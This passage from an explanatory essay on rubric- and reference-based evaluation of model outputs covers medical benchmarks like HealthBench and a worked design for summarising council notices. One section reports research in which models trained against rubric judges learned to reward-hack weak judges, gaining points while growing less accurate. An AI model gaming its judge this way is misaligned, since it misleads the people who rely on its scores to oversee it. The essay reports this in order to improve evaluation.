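The 6 points for suggesting phone calls may reflect one physician's idea of good advice. Many sensible people would instead tell the user to hold the phone higher. A rubric replaces the judge's taste with its author's, which is easier to inspect but affects the score of every response.

Rubrics can also award points for things the prompt didn't request. Zhao and colleagues gave points for stating the relevant medical rule and naming its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. Models earned 17% of the available points for this, compared with 37% for applying the rule to the patient. The researchers defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician verify the advice. That is a good reason to want citations, but the test would be fairer if the prompts asked for them.

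Agreement between judges doesn't reveal whether a rubric's author had odd priorities. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), model judges' scores correlated at only 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric, and at 0.62 when they were given a common rubric structure. Much of the agreement came from the shared structure, and judges would agree just as well if that structure reflected odd priorities.

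Zhao and colleagues' main safeguard is to link every medical claim in a criterion to a passage in a specific version of a guideline or textbook, and to have physicians confirm that the passage applies to the patient. The link also shows which criteria to revisit when a guideline changes. It can justify a claim but not its weight, since guidelines don't include point values for citations. *HealthBench Professional* (OpenMFM, 2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example in the benchmark. Another test, which takes little extra work, is to have a second team write rubrics for some of the prompts without seeing the first set, and check whether the models rank in the same order.

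References need similar care, because annotators judged many of the CNN/DailyMail ones unfaithful to their articles. Someone can check each unit against the source article and delete any that the article doesn't support. Where writers could reasonably choose different facts, several references are better than one. The older Pyramid method, which Liu and colleagues adapted, weights each fact by the number of writers who included it. If all four writers mention a closing date and only one mentions the roof, the date has a weight of 4 and the roof 1, so a summary with only the date scores 4/5.

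### What a narrow target leaves out

Content units measure only whether a summary contains the reference's facts. A summary could contain all ten units plus an invented fact and still get full recall. Similarly, a rubric doesn't measure anything its author didn't list.

Some scores are hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians' responses scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, even though the physicians had unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the version inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. These totals don't show whether the models gave better answers or the rubrics reward thoroughness that a doctor writing to a colleague would think unnecessary, and overlook a sense of priority that the colleague would value.

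A partial fix is to measure several qualities and report them separately, including at least one that extra text can only worsen, such as the number of unsupported claims. Serious errors need a separate rule because an average can hide them. Zhao and colleagues give a response no points if it contains a listed safety-critical error, such as altering a reported test value.

An evaluator can also ask users which response they prefer overall, as long as the answers don't count toward the score for the targeted quality. When users prefer the model that scores lower, reading those cases is a good way to find out what the rubric lacks, though sometimes users will just have preferred the bold text.

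### When models train on the rubric

Developers now use rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, and models can learn to satisfy the judge that scores them without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. One model judge supplied the reward, and three stronger judges checked its verdicts.

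With a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, the reward kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. When the model started to earn credit for a criterion, all three stronger judges rejected that credit in 39% of cases early in medical training and 65% by the end. In these cases, the weak judge had typically accepted half of a two-part criterion, assumed something the response never stated, or accepted a response that only addressed the right general topic. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share they all rejected in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%.

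The second problem was the rubric itself, which a better judge didn't solve. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong judges preferred the tuned model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% without it. On seven-point scales, the tuned model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

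The verdicts without a rubric need some caution because they are unconstrained preferences, which this kind of evaluation is meant to avoid. But a taste for length can't explain them, because the judges favoured the shorter responses. The researchers also counted factual claims and found that the tuned model made more of them, including more false ones.

They suggest that the rubrics put too much weight on what a response should include and too little on what it should leave out. Criteria that reward including something carried 90% of the weight in their automatically generated rubrics and 76% in HealthBench. Negative points don't necessarily correct this. The 5-point deduction in the neck-pain example penalizes an omission, so a model still has to write more to avoid it.

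Training on explicit criteria can shorten responses. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's final answers fell from an average of 683 tokens to 364 after training on a smaller set of reusable health criteria, and to 425 after training on human-written rubrics. The paper warns that short answers can still exploit a judge, and recommends testing with criteria written independently, checking for templated responses and updating the rubric regularly.

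Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding criteria for undesirable behaviour and changing the weights, but haven't tested either. Splitting two-part criteria should help with the most common mistake their judges made. The most important precaution for evaluation is to keep some prompts, criteria and judges out of training. A model that has learned to score well with one judge under one rubric should then lose part of its advantage.

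### A worked design for summarising public notices

Suppose a town council wants to choose between two models for turning notices, like the one about the library, into text messages. It could apply the six decisions as follows.

**Quality.** A resident who reads only the message should be able to act correctly. The council writes this down before looking at any output.

The notice is the anchor, so the evaluation doesn't depend on one person's summary. Two staff members separately list the facts a resident would need, and a third resolves any differences. For the library notice, the list has the same four facts as before: the two dates, where to return books, and the pause in fines.

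For each fact, judges mark whether the message states it correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. They also mark whether the message contains any other claim that the notice doesn't support.

Three people label the messages for 50 notices, and the council has a model label the same messages. If the model matches the majority label about as well as each person matches the other two, the council can use it to judge the rest. The council also changes a date in 20 correct messages to test whether the model detects the error.

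The prompt sets a 45-word limit, and a program rejects anything longer. The council reports average length but doesn't adjust for it.

**Sample size.** A difference of 5 percentage points in correct facts would be enough to change the council's choice. In the first 50 notices, the per-notice difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points. The formula gives $(2.80 \times 25/5)^2 = 196$, so the council uses 200 new notices.

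The table applies this to the two earlier summaries of the library notice and to a third: "The library closes for roof repairs on 3 March and reopens on 7 March. Please return books to the post office. There will be no fines."

| Summary | Correct | Silent | Wrong | Other unsupported claims | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (terse, complete) | 4 | 0 | 0 | None | 20 |
| B (smooth, nearly empty) | 0 | 4 | 0 | A "safer and more comfortable" library | 41 |
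| C (clear, one wrong date) | 3 | 0 | 1 | None | 26 |

C has three of the four facts and reads better than A, but for ten days it would send people to a closed library. The council therefore decides in advance that a model with a clearly higher rate of wrong facts can't win, whatever its other scores.

Residents may still find A curt. A separate group compares pairs of messages that both got every fact right and picks the one that is easier to read. The council lets this group decide between the two models if they are within 5 points of each other on correct facts and neither makes more errors than the other.
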